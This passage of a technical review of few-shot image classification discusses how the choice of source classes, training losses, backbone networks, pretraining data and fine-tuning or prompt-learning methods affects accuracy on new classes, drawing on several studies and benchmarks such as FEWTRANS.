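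The splits used oracle features, so they carried information from the labels of all 7.1 million images in the pool. With MoCo features, merging still worked but splitting did not. So a team can merge labels that are too fine without paying for more annotation, but this study offers no similar way to make coarse labels finer.

### Diverse classes and difficult classes

Sbai and colleagues measured a class's diversity by how widely its features scatter, and its difficulty by how often a network trained on the whole pool misclassified it. They sorted the 6,000 classes into ten groups by one measure or the other and trained on 64 classes from each group.

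The most diverse classes also happened to be closest to the miniImageNet test classes, so this comparison alone would be misleading. A controlled comparison therefore used classes from each group with the same average distance to the test classes. The differences became much smaller, especially on birds, but about 5 points remained between the best and worst groups. Classes of slightly below-average diversity worked best, and easy classes worked better than difficult ones.

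The result for difficulty is surprising, since one might expect a network to learn more from hard distinctions. Some difficult classes may have poor labels, for example because they overlap with other classes in the pool. Sbai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why an earlier study found little effect

Huh, Agrawal and Efros had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016). They pretrained AlexNet, an eight-layer network, on many versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC, photographs for detecting 20 kinds of object, and on SUN, scenes in 397 classes. The PASCAL scores below are mean average precision, a measure of detection quality, and the SUN scores are accuracies.

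| Source images | Classes × images per class | PASCAL detection | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500 × 1,000 | 57.1 | 50.6% |
| 500,000 | 1,000 × 500 | 57.0 | 49.7% |
| 250,000 | 250 × 1,000 | 54.8 | 45.7% |
| 250,000 | 1,000 × 250 | 52.5 | 46.7% |
| 125,000 | 125 × 1,000 | 50.6 | 42.2% |
| 125,000 | 1,000 × 125 | 49.8 | 42.3% |

Using more classes with fewer images of each, or the reverse, never changed a score by more than 2.3 points. Merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 127 broad ones lowered the PASCAL score only from 58.3 to 55.5. Removing every class that appears in PASCAL, which left 771 classes, lowered it from 58.3 to 57.8.

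The most important difference in design came after pretraining. Huh and colleagues fine-tuned on full training sets for tens of thousands of steps, so the target images could correct weaknesses in the features. Sbai and colleagues froze the backbone and used at most five images per class. Huh and colleagues had suspected that fine-tuning might have this effect, and suggested that one-shot learning or nearest-neighbour matching might be a better test.

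One of their experiments supports the suspicion. They sorted images into fine ImageNet classes by nearest neighbour, using frozen features from the network trained on 127 broad classes. Accuracy was about 15% lower than with a network trained on the fine classes. With fine-tuning, the broad labels had lowered results by only about 3 points on PASCAL and SUN. The 15% gap overstates the effect of broad labels, because the comparison network had trained on the classes used in the test.

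Their comparison of budgets could also have missed a peak, because they tested nothing between 125 classes with 1,000 images each and 1,000 classes with 125 images each. If accuracy rises and then falls as the number of classes grows, these two divisions could lie on opposite sides of the best one and score the same.

The network may matter too. In Sbai and colleagues' experiments, the choice of source set made less difference with the four-layer backbone than with the deep ones, and AlexNet is also shallow. Another explanation, from Sbai and colleagues, is that moving to a different dataset and task has an effect large enough to hide differences between the features.

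*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) supports the finding of Huh and colleagues on a larger scale. It compared pretraining on 30 million images using labels for about 1,000 classes with pretraining using labels for 18,000. The finer labels did not improve object detection. The target was again a large labelled dataset, and even with 1,000 classes there were about 30,000 source images per class.

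### A theory of coverage

Two groups have worked out when a source set should be varied enough. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider T source tasks with n₁ examples each. Every input has d numbers, but all the tasks depend on the same k features, which are weighted sums of those numbers. Each task combines the k features with its own weights. The learner finds the features from the source tasks, freezes them and fits only k weights to the n₂ target examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected excess error on the target task is at most a constant times

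σ² · [ k·d·log(κn₁) / (c·n₁·T) + (k + log(1/δ)) / n₂ ]

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and κ compares the largest and smallest variance of the inputs. The constant c measures how well the source inputs cover the directions in which the target inputs vary. The first term is the error from imperfect features, which more source data reduces. The second is the error from fitting k weights to few target examples.

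Suppose d = 1,000, k = 10, and there are 100 source tasks with 10,000 examples each and 50 target examples. Dropping the constants and logarithms and setting c = 1, the source term is 10 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 and the target term is 10/50 = 0.2, in units of σ². Learning from the target examples alone would give about 1,000/50 = 20. Reaching the combined 0.21 without source data would take almost 5,000 target examples. More source data could remove at most the 0.01, and only more target examples can reduce the rest.

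The source term depends on the product n₁T, so in this theory 50 tasks with 20,000 examples each are as good as 100 with 10,000. This is close to what Huh and colleagues observed, but the theorem requires diverse source tasks, meaning that their weight vectors cover all k directions about equally. Formally, if W is the matrix whose columns are the T weight vectors, the square of its k-th largest singular value must be at least of order T/k.

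Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend this to other losses, including the logistic loss for classification, and put the degree of diversity into the bound as a number ν:

excess error ≲ (1/ν) · √((C_H + t·C_F) / (n·t)) + √(C_F / m)

Here t is the number of source tasks, n the number of examples in each and m the number of target examples. C_H measures how complex the shared features can be, and C_F how complex the part specific to each task can be. ν limits how much worse the learned features can be for the least favourable new task than on average for the source tasks.

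For linear tasks, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ over the source tasks, where w is a task's weight vector. Suppose there are two shared features, shape and colour, and every weight vector has length 1:

| Source tasks | Smallest eigenvalue | Effect on the source term |
|---|---|---|
| Rely equally on shape and colour, in varied combinations | 0.5 | Smallest possible |
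| Rely 90% on shape and 10% on colour (squared weights) | 0.1 | Five times larger |
| Rely on shape alone | 0 | No guarantee |

In the middle row, bringing the source term back down would take 25 times as many images per task, because the term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the last row, no number of images would help, because the source labels contain no information about colour. Training therefore does not favour a network that represents colour over one that represents something useless in its place, and a target task that depends on colour gains nothing from transfer.

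This may explain the results on birds. Telling bird species apart requires features that few other classes need. A set of 64 random classes may hardly cover those features, while 5,704 classes cover them weakly but with millions of images.

The theory is limited by its assumption that one set of features serves all tasks perfectly. The theorem of Du and colleagues also requires many more target examples than features, but a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 images and a backbone often has hundreds of features. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume the same kind of input in every task. Du and colleagues allow different inputs, but if X-rays vary in a direction in which the source photographs do not, c is zero and the bound is infinite.

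Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, drop the assumption that all tasks share their features exactly. In their linear model with p input numbers, each task's weights vary with variance 1 in k shared directions and with variance φ in the other p − k. The share of the variation that lies in the shared directions is

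k / (k + φ(p − k))

With p = 100 and k = 5, the share is 84% when φ is 0.01 and 34% when φ is 0.1. The theory and simulations link a larger share to better recovery of the shared directions, and better recovery to better predictions on new tasks.

They call φ "task diversity", a term the earlier papers use in nearly the opposite sense. Both results can hold, because source tasks help when they combine the useful features in many ways and hurt when each one depends on features that no other task uses. Datta and colleagues also cite 2022 experiments by Kumar and colleagues, in which repeated or similar tasks were sometimes beneficial and neural networks rarely achieved the theoretical gains from diversity.

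### Fine labels and coarse labels

In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained a vision transformer on the full ImageNet with labels from different levels of the WordNet hierarchy, where the same photograph can be labeled "dog" or "poodle". They then fine-tuned it on the standard 1,000 classes. The finest labels gave the best results. With only about 1,000 broad classes, pretraining gave hardly any improvement over training on the target set alone, despite using roughly ten times as many images. In tests on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, finer labels helped only if the hierarchy was meaningful and the source and target labels depended on similar features.

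Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* with a simplified model in which each image consists of patches. Some patches show a feature common to the broad class, such as the shape of a cat's ears. Others show a feature of the subclass, such as the fur of one breed, and the rest are noise. In a hard image, such as a close-up of fur, the common feature is missing.

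A two-layer network trained on "cat" and "dog" provably learns only the common features well, because these are enough to make the training loss small. It therefore still fails on hard images. A network trained on breeds has to learn the rarer features too, and its error is small on both easy and hard images.

The proof assumes that source and target images come from the same distribution and that the target labels are the broad classes, so it does not cover few-shot tasks with unfamiliar classes, such as new dog breeds. Finer labels plausibly help there too, because they stop the network from mapping all dogs to nearly the same features. However, the splitting experiments suggest a limit. With 38,400 images, accuracy fell when finer labels left too few images per class, whereas the full ImageNet has enough images for thousands of fine classes.

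### Choosing source classes for a known target

If the target is known, a smaller source set can be better than a larger one. Huh and colleagues split the ImageNet classes into two dissimilar groups, mostly living things in one and inanimate objects in the other. A network pretrained on all 1,000 classes, with only its last layer retrained for one group, did worse on that group than a network trained on it alone.

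The pattern is similar when target data is plentiful. In *Efficient Conditional Pre-training for Transfer Learning* (2020), pretraining on 12% of the source images, filtered for relevance to the target, worked as well for an image segmentation task as pretraining on all of them.

Lafargue, Bendou and colleagues (2024), in *Few and Fewer*, tried the idea on few-shot tasks. They started with a 12-layer ResNet trained on the 712 ImageNet source classes of Meta-Dataset and proceeded as follows:

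1. Run the network, with its original output layer, on images from the target.
2. Average the probabilities it gives to each source class.
3. Fine-tune the network on the source images of the 50 classes with the highest averages.
4. Freeze it and use a nearest-centroid classifier on the support set.

Step 1 used either unlabelled images of the same kind as the target or the support set itself. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on 5-way 5-shot tasks, next to the effect of fine-tuning directly on the support set.

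| Target | Original network | 50 classes, chosen with unlabelled images | 50 classes, chosen with the support set | Fine-tuned on the support set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 87.8% | +2.3 | +2.2 | −19.0 |
| Textures | 70.1% | +3.0 | +2.8 | −3.1 |
| Fungi | 74.9% | +1.9 | +1.7 | −8.3 |
| Characters (Omniglot) | 81.5% | +3.6 | +2.9 | +3.5 |
| Aircraft | 63.2% | +0.5 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Traffic signs | 74.1% | −1.5 | −1.2 | +6.2 |
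| Average of eight targets | | +1.6 | +1.4 | −3.7 |

The gains depend on what the source set contains. For birds, the probabilities were spread over about 50 bird classes, which made an ideal subset. ImageNet has only a few kinds of aircraft. For traffic signs, the class with the highest probability was "nematode", a worm, and the chosen subset lowered accuracy. Omniglot is an exception, since it gained the most even though ImageNet contains no handwriting.

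The losses in the last column are partly due to settings. Lafargue and colleagues say that fine-tuning on the support set was very sensitive to its settings, and that choosing them without validation data is the main obstacle.

Training a new network for every task takes a lot of computation, so they also grouped the 712 classes into eleven clusters of related classes and fine-tuned one copy of the network on each in advance. For a new task, they picked the copy that best classified the support set. This gained 1.1 points on average on Meta-Dataset's variable tasks, while always picking the copy that was actually best for each task would have gained 2 to 6 points.

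These gains are small compared with the 32-point gain from related source classes on birds. Fine-tuning can shift a network towards classes it has already learned, but it can't supply classes missing from the source. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' 2026 method predicts the best source from among whole datasets, which gives it more options when no single collection contains suitable classes.

### What holds across targets

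Pretraining on classes related to the target raised few-shot accuracy in almost every comparison, and the gain depended on how specialised the target was. It was a few points for mixed everyday photographs. For birds, it was larger than the effect of any other choice in these studies, and a few thousand photographs of other species were enough to get it. A team that knows its target should therefore label related classes first.

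If the target is unknown, a broad range of classes is the safer choice, and most collections have more images per class than they need. The best number per class is less certain. Estimates run from about 30 to 100 for small images and mixed targets, and lower for birds. The number also changed with the total budget and the training method, so a team would have to measure it on validation classes similar to its target.

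The choice matters much less if the target task has thousands of labelled images and the network can fine-tune on them. It is unclear whether the choice still matters for a backbone pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, because the networks in these experiments were small by current standards.

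## Training objective, model size and fine-tuning

After choosing its source images, a team still has to choose a loss, a network and a way of adapting to the support set. Several choices that raise accuracy on new photographs of the source classes lower it on new classes. Source-class accuracy is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing, although a team can measure it before a target task exists.

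### Losses that raise ImageNet accuracy

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine losses. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which turns the class scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. The other eight mostly change the target probabilities or keep the scores from growing too large. Label smoothing, for example, might set a target of 90.01% for the correct class and 0.01% for each of the other 999, instead of 100% and zero.

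After tuning, seven of the eight alternatives beat the baseline on ImageNet by a clear margin, between 0.5 and 0.9 points. Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on their features for each of eight other photograph collections. They also measured how far each loss had pulled the ImageNet classes apart:

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two images)

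Distance here is one minus the cosine similarity of two feature vectors. If two photographs are on average 0.3 apart when they share a class and 0.5 apart overall, R² is 0.4. The last column of the table gives the average over all eight collections after fine-tuning the whole network on the target images.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Bird species, frozen | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average, fine-tuned |
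|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 55.4% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 53.6% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 45.4% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 21.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The baseline had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best frozen features for most of the other datasets. Across the nine losses, class separation and average accuracy on the other datasets had a rank correlation of −0.93.

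Losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature τ in cosine softmax. This loss scores each class by the cosine similarity between the image's features and the class's weights, divided by τ. Suppose the cosine for the correct class is 0.2 higher than for each of the other 999. At τ = 0.01 the network gives the correct class a probability of almost 100%, so training can improve little. At τ = 0.08 the probability is only 1.2%, so training has to push the classes much further apart.

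| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Bird species | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 57.2% | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.56 | 50.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 35.5% | 25.7% | 63.2% |

Between the last two rows, accuracy on cars drops by 19 points while ImageNet accuracy stays the same, so ImageNet accuracy alone would not show the difference between the two networks.

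Networks with more class separation did better, however, when Kornblith and colleagues discarded the output layer and relearned the ImageNet classes from 40 images each. They describe well-separated features as overfitted to the source classes, not to the source images. The pets collection fits this description, since 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes and it was the only collection where slightly more separation consistently helped.

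### Separation and neural collapse

These results do not necessarily contradict the neural collapse explanation of Galanti and colleagues, who attribute good few-shot accuracy to features that cluster tightly around their class means. Their explanation requires tight clusters in the *target* classes, whereas Kornblith and colleagues measured the source classes. The argument that tight clustering carries over from source to target classes assumes that both are drawn from the same population, and a collection of car models is not a random sample of the population that produced ImageNet's mixture of animals, tools and vehicles.

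A loss that pulls together the features of all photographs in a source class such as "sports car" also shrinks the differences between models of sports car. In the earlier example with 64 features, halving the distance between two class means while leaving the other variation unchanged raises the 5-shot error from 12% to 36%.

Few-shot experiments disagree on whether greater class separation helps. Kornblith and colleagues cite Goldblum and colleagues, who raised accuracy on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS with a method that increases class separation, and Liu and colleagues, who raised few-shot accuracy with one that decreases it. Goldblum and colleagues' result is what the theory would predict, since both benchmarks split their classes at random. Chen and colleagues' results also fit the theory. Baseline++, whose output layer works much like cosine softmax, was competitive on miniImageNet and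 on birds when the source classes came from the same collection, but scored 3.6 points below Baseline when trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference between the losses. The best loss was only 0.2 points above the baseline, within the margin of error. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses have nearly the same features except in about the last third of the network, which fine-tuning changes substantially. They fine-tuned on full training sets, though, and a support set of five images may be too small to make up for a poor choice of loss.

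### Objectives and networks at increasing distance

ImageNet-CoG, the benchmark with five levels of semantic distance from the ImageNet source classes, from level 1 (nearest) to level 5 (farthest), allows the same comparison for other training choices. The table shows how many percentage points networks from Sariyildiz and colleagues score above or below an ordinary ResNet-50, with a linear classifier on frozen features.

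| Network | Source classes, all images | Level 1, all images | Level 5, all images | Level 1, one image | Level 5, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (self-supervised) | −1.0 | +3.2 | +5.6 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | −1.5 | +2.3 | +4.4 | −8.7 | −1.5 |
| CutMix | +2.5 | −3.1 | −6.2 | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| Mixup | +1.5 | −2.9 | −4.7 | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| DeiT-S (small vision transformer) | +3.8 | +1.1 | −0.5 | +5.8 | +1.7 |
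| NAT-M4 (architecture found by automatic search) | +3.7 | +3.8 | +2.6 | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | +2.3 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| DeiT-B, distilled (large vision transformer) | +8.4 | +5.8 | +5.5 | +8.7 | +3.8 |

CutMix and Mixup combine training images and their labels. CutMix could, for example, cover 30% of a dog photograph with part of a boat photograph and label the result 70% dog and 30% boat, while Mixup blends the pixels of two whole images. Both improve accuracy on the source classes. When all the images of the new classes are used, however, they fall further behind the ordinary network as the new classes become more distant from the source classes. With only one image per class, they keep a small lead on nearby classes. Losses show a similar pattern, in which a method can sharpen the features for the source classes and discard detail that other classes need.

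Self-supervised training shows the opposite pattern. With all the images, DINO's advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 grows from 3.2 points on level 1 to 5.6 on level 5. Sariyildiz and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks generalise especially well to new classes.

Their few-shot results limit that conclusion. On level 1, DINO needs 64 images per class to overtake the ordinary network. On level 3 it needs 16, and on level 5 it is ahead from the first image, though by less than half a point. A likely reason is that training without labels does less to bring different photographs of the same kind of thing together. The scatter within each class makes the centroids less accurate, especially when they come from one or two images. Labels reduce this scatter for classes close to the source, but help less as the distance grows.

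Small transformers lost their lead on level 5 when the classifier had all the images, and Sariyildiz and colleagues therefore describe them as overfitting to the source classes. With up to 128 images per class, however, DeiT-S stayed between 1 and 2 points ahead of the ResNet-50 on that level. The number of features may explain part of this, since DeiT-S has 384 and the ResNet-50 has 2,048, although the networks have about the same number of weights. With fewer features, a linear classifier is less likely to overfit the examples when they are scarce, but has less information to use when they are plentiful. Sariyildiz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

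Larger networks did better at every distance. The strongest overall was the large distilled transformer, which has almost four times as many weights as the ResNet-50 and also used larger images. But NAT-M4 beat the ResNet-50 on every level with about a third as many weights, whether it used one image or all of them.

### Pretraining, episodes and fine-tuning in one pipeline

All those networks learned from ImageNet and stayed frozen. Hu and colleagues asked what happens when a simple method can also use outside data and adapt to each task. Their pipeline has three stages:

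1. Pretrain a backbone on a large outside collection without class labels.
2. Train it further on episodes built from the source classes, as a Prototypical Network with cosine distance. This stage takes 200,000 episodes.
3. Fine-tune the whole backbone on the support set of each target task, if the task needs it.

The choice of network affected accuracy even before episodic training and fine-tuning. On Meta-Dataset, a small vision transformer pretrained with DINO averaged 67.4%, compared with 63.8% for a ResNet-50 pretrained in the same way. Training the same transformer on ImageNet with labels made almost no difference, giving an average of 67.5%. Labels helped more on the two smaller benchmarks, where the network trained with them was ahead by 1.8 points on miniImageNet and 4.8 on CIFAR-FS. The miniImageNet comparison is not fair, however, because the labels included the target classes.

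The gain from training on episodes was much larger on CIFAR-FS, at 22 points, than on miniImageNet. Much of the CIFAR-FS gain could come from seeing more images similar to the target's, since Hu and colleagues did not compare episodic training with ordinary training on the same source classes.

At each fine-tuning step, the network computes the class centroids from the original support images and then classifies altered copies of those images, for example cropped or recoloured ones. With one example per class, an unaltered image would coincide with its own centroid, so the network would learn little from classifying it.

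Hu and colleagues consider fine-tuning necessary when a task comes from an unfamiliar domain, but its results depend on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The support set is too small for choosing the best rate, so they draw five extra labelled tasks from each domain and try four rates, including zero, which leaves the network unchanged. Someone with only a single support set could not choose the rate this way.

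### Choosing the pretraining and the adaptation separately

A team could save a lot of work if the best pretraining method were the same however it used the support set. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* tests this on 5-way 5-shot tasks, 2,000 from each of nine Meta-Dataset collections. It pairs 25 pretrained networks with eight ways of using the support set, and counts the two choices as independent if changing one never reverses the ranking of the options for the other by more than the margin of error.

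These are seven of the networks with four of the test-time methods:

| Pretraining | Network | Matching Networks rule | Nearest centroid | Logistic regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, ordinary | ResNet-12 | 63.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet, episodes | ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 79.0% | 79.6% | 84.9% |
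| ImageNet, DINO | ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 78.3% | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | Large transformer | 76.8% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet, DINO | Large transformer | 76.4% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| 400 million image–text pairs, CLIP | Large transformer | 78.1% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 90.3% |

Accuracy mostly rises from top to bottom in every column and from left to right in every row. Researchers can therefore improve pretraining and adaptation one at a time, and combining the best of each will give the best pair.

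The full results contain at least one clear exception to this independence. With the Matching Networks rule, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet episodes is 1.7 points behind FEAT, an episodic method trained on miniImageNet. After fine-tuning it is 1.6 points ahead, and both gaps are larger than the margins of error. The network trained on richer data may contain useful information that only fine-tuning brings out. Independence is therefore a good approximation for choosing between very different backbones, but it is less reliable for choosing between similar ones.

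The table is also further evidence against pretraining with episodes alone. With the same ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, ordinary training beat episodic training by 10.6 points with nearest centroids and by 6.5 after fine-tuning. Episodic training on all of ImageNet produced only slightly better features than ordinary training on miniImageNet's 38,400 photographs.

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* reports that the error on target tasks falls as a power law with the number of source classes, but not with the number of images per class. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of classes cuts the error by the same proportion. However, the 2021 study of scaling laws found that the benefit levelled off after about 200 ImageNet classes, so the exact curve is unsettled. On two target collections, a larger pretraining set did not always help.

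The 2023 study also compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on few-shot tasks. The two were closely related for self-supervised networks but not for networks trained with labels. One would expect this if labelled training can improve ImageNet accuracy by fitting the source classes more closely. A self-supervised network never sees the labels, so its ImageNet accuracy already tests how well its features work for classes that were not specified in training.

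### Why results on fine-tuning disagree

The same study found that fine-tuning the whole network was the best way to use the support set, even in 5-way 1-shot tasks, where one would expect severe overfitting. The advantage of full fine-tuning grew with the number of classes, the number of examples and the distance between the source and target data. Methods that limit overfitting by training only part of the network did worse. In Lafargue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on the support set lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average and by 19 points on birds.

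The fine-tuning settings are a likely reason for the disagreement. Luo and colleagues tested their effect in 2026 while building FEWTRANS, the benchmark behind the comparison of ten pretrained networks described earlier. They fine-tuned a small DINOv2 network on ten 1-shot tasks from the EuroSAT satellite collection and searched for the best settings for each task. Between tasks, the best learning rate varied 25-fold for the backbone and 20-fold for the output layer, and the best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40. On a single task, accuracy could range from about 20% to more than 60% depending on the settings.

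Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing the settings on a large labelled validation set from the target collection. Luo and colleagues object that nobody with a real few-shot task has such a set. They call the practice the "validation set illusion" and count *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, which Luo also led, among the studies that used it.

The usual alternative is cross-validation, which holds out part of the training data for testing, trains on the rest, and repeats with other parts held out. With one example per class, there is nothing to hold out. With five examples per class, five-fold cross-validation trains on four and tests on the fifth, so it chooses settings for a 4-shot task using very few test images. In their experiments, settings chosen this way did worse than settings chosen from many tasks, especially with few examples.

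They also found that the choice of photographs matters as much as the settings. For the small DINOv2 network on EuroSAT, the 95% range of 1-shot accuracy extended from below 50% to above 80% when only the sampled task changed. Papers on pretrained networks often report one to three tasks, which is too few to rank two methods that differ by a few points.

### How FEWTRANS works

From more than 40 candidate datasets, Luo and colleagues kept only those with class names in ordinary language, so that they could include image–text models, and used one dataset for each type of image. They dropped datasets on which modern networks already score close to the maximum, such as photographs of pets and food, and datasets with many wrong labels. The ten remaining datasets contain sketches of the ImageNet classes, textures, small everyday photographs (CIFAR-100), flowers, frames from videos of human actions,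 satellite images, quick drawings, fungi, plant diseases and aircraft.

For most collections, each task has 2 to 15 classes and at most ten examples of each. The classes have different numbers of examples, as they would in practice. There are 600 tasks from each collection, 6,000 in all, and every method is tested on the same tasks.

To avoid choosing settings, FEWTRANS averages over them:

1. Find the settings that work best on average on a separate dataset.
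2. Build a grid around them by multiplying and dividing each learning rate by five and adding shorter and longer training times.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the network for every combination on the grid.
4. Add up the class scores from all the copies, divide by the number of copies, and choose the class with the highest average.

The score for a query image x is S(x) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ(x), where gᵢ is the classifier trained with the i-th of N settings. For networks without a text encoder, a grid with three values for each of two learning rates and the training time has 27 combinations.

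A test with nine combinations of the two learning rates shows what the averaging does. The table gives average accuracy over 50 1-shot tasks.

| Target | Worst setting | Average setting | Best setting | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 42.5% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Aircraft | 60.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 63.4% |

On satellite images, the averaged predictions came within a point of the best setting, which nobody could have identified in advance. On aircraft images, they beat every individual setting, because copies of the model trained differently make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them.

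The average still depends partly on the bad settings. Luo and colleagues regard this as fair, since a method that fails easily is risky to use. They report a correlation of 0.38 between a method's sensitivity to its settings and the accuracy it loses compared with its best setting, so sensitivity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in that loss. Averaging also requires a separate training run for every combination of settings on every task.

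### The pretrained network against the adaptation method

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned all ten pretrained networks in this way. The networks trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet images had similar averages, except for the older ResNet-50, so the table shows only the best of them.

| Pretrained network | Pretraining images | Average of ten | Satellite | Fungi | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
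| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 68.9% | 84.1% | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| iBOT, base size | 1.3 million | 78.0% | 89.1% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| Big Transfer, ResNet-101 | 14 million | 79.5% | 87.0% | 67.9% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, base size | 400 million, with captions | 82.7% | 88.5% | 54.8% | 78.8% |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million | 82.8% | 87.0% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| DINOv2, base size | 142 million | 85.3% | 87.7% | 74.9% | 70.3% |

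The small DINOv2 network beat every base-size ImageNet network by at least 4.8 points on average, although base-size transformers have about four times as many weights. The base DINOv2 network scored another 2.5 points higher. More pretraining data thus seems to matter more than a larger network, at least over this range. The gain from more data varies by dataset. On satellite images, the network with the least pretraining data, apart from the ResNet-50, did as well as any other. CLIP was the best on aircraft, but on fungi it beat only the ResNet-50, a weakness that Luo and colleagues link to rare class names.

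They then kept one network, the image encoder of CLIP, and compared nine ways of adapting it.

| Method | What it trains | Average of ten | Plant diseases | Quick drawings | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | The output layer only | 77.2% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 95.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 81.0% | 83.7% | 78.9% | 95.9% |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 81.2% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 96.1% |
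| BitFit | Only the constant added in each unit | 81.2% | 83.5% | 77.3% | 96.8% |
| Visual prompt tuning | Extra inputs to the transformer | 82.1% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 97.0% |
| TSA | Small modules attached to the frozen network | 82.3% | 86.2% | 78.3% | 96.9% |

Eight of the nine methods change how the backbone processes an image, and their averages are within 1.3 points of one another. Replacing the pretrained network can change the average by 8 points or more. The main finding of FEWTRANS is that the choice of pretrained network can matter much more than the choice among these adaptation methods.

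Full fine-tuning beat a linear classifier on frozen features by 3.8 points on average, with gains of 8 points on plant diseases and quick drawings, 6 on satellite images and less than 1 on flowers. The gains were generally largest on images unlike ordinary photographs, but the gain on sketches of the ImageNet classes was only 1 point.

In Luo and colleagues' table, all seven lighter methods beat full fine-tuning, by 0.2 to 1.3 points, although they write that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms the lighter methods. In a separate test of 6,000 paired tasks, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.85 points. A difference that size would almost never arise by chance over so many tasks, but it is small, and on six of the ten collections there was no significant difference. LoRA is also better suited to limited hardware. It needed 5.5 hours for 600 tasks on one graphics card, against 13.3 for full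 fine-tuning, and 7 gigabytes of memory against 12.

Full fine-tuning does not overfit because many tiny changes, spread over the whole network, can reshape the final features without destroying what the model learned in pretraining. Luo and colleagues measured how far the weights in each transformer block moved from their pretrained values. The distance was 0.01 to 0.07 under full fine-tuning and 0.4 to 1.0 under LoRA, yet the features in the last blocks changed more under full fine-tuning.

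This is a plausible account of why full fine-tuning works, but it doesn't show that small weight movements prevent overfitting. LoRA moved the weights further and did slightly better. Luo and colleagues also found that the later blocks changed most, whereas Guo and colleagues had found the largest relative change in the first layer of a small network. The two studies used different networks and targets, and only Guo and colleagues divided the change by the size of the weights.

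### Adapting image–text models

Image–text models such as CLIP have a second encoder for text, so they can recognise a class with no labelled examples by comparing a photograph's features with those of the class names. Several methods improve on this through prompt learning, which adds a few learned vectors to the model's input alongside the class name.

FEWTRANS tests them in two ways. In one, the query images come from the classes in the support set. In the other, the model adapts to examples of some classes and then must recognise other classes from the same collection using only their names.

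| Method | Classes with examples | Other classes, names only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 69.1% | 69.3% |
| CoOp (prompt learning) | 80.1% | 66.8% |
| CoCoOp (prompt learning) | 81.5% | 64.4% |
| MaPLe (prompt learning) | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning both encoders | 82.7% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning the text encoder only | 83.8% | 71.2% |

Compared with plain CLIP, all three prompt methods raised accuracy on the classes with examples and lowered it on the others, because their prompts had fitted the particular classes in the support set. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in both tests. It beat the prompt methods by up to 7 points in the second column, a much larger gap than those between adaptation methods for images alone. The prompt results support the view that an improvement on the classes at hand can hide a loss on new ones, in this case during adaptation.

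The newest network in FEWTRANS is DINOv2, from 2023, so the benchmark's exact ranking will become outdated. There is less evidence on more recent backbones. In 2025 tests on medical images, larger versions of DINOv3 were not consistently better, which suggests that larger models and more data still cannot replace the right kind of images.

### Which choices depend on distance

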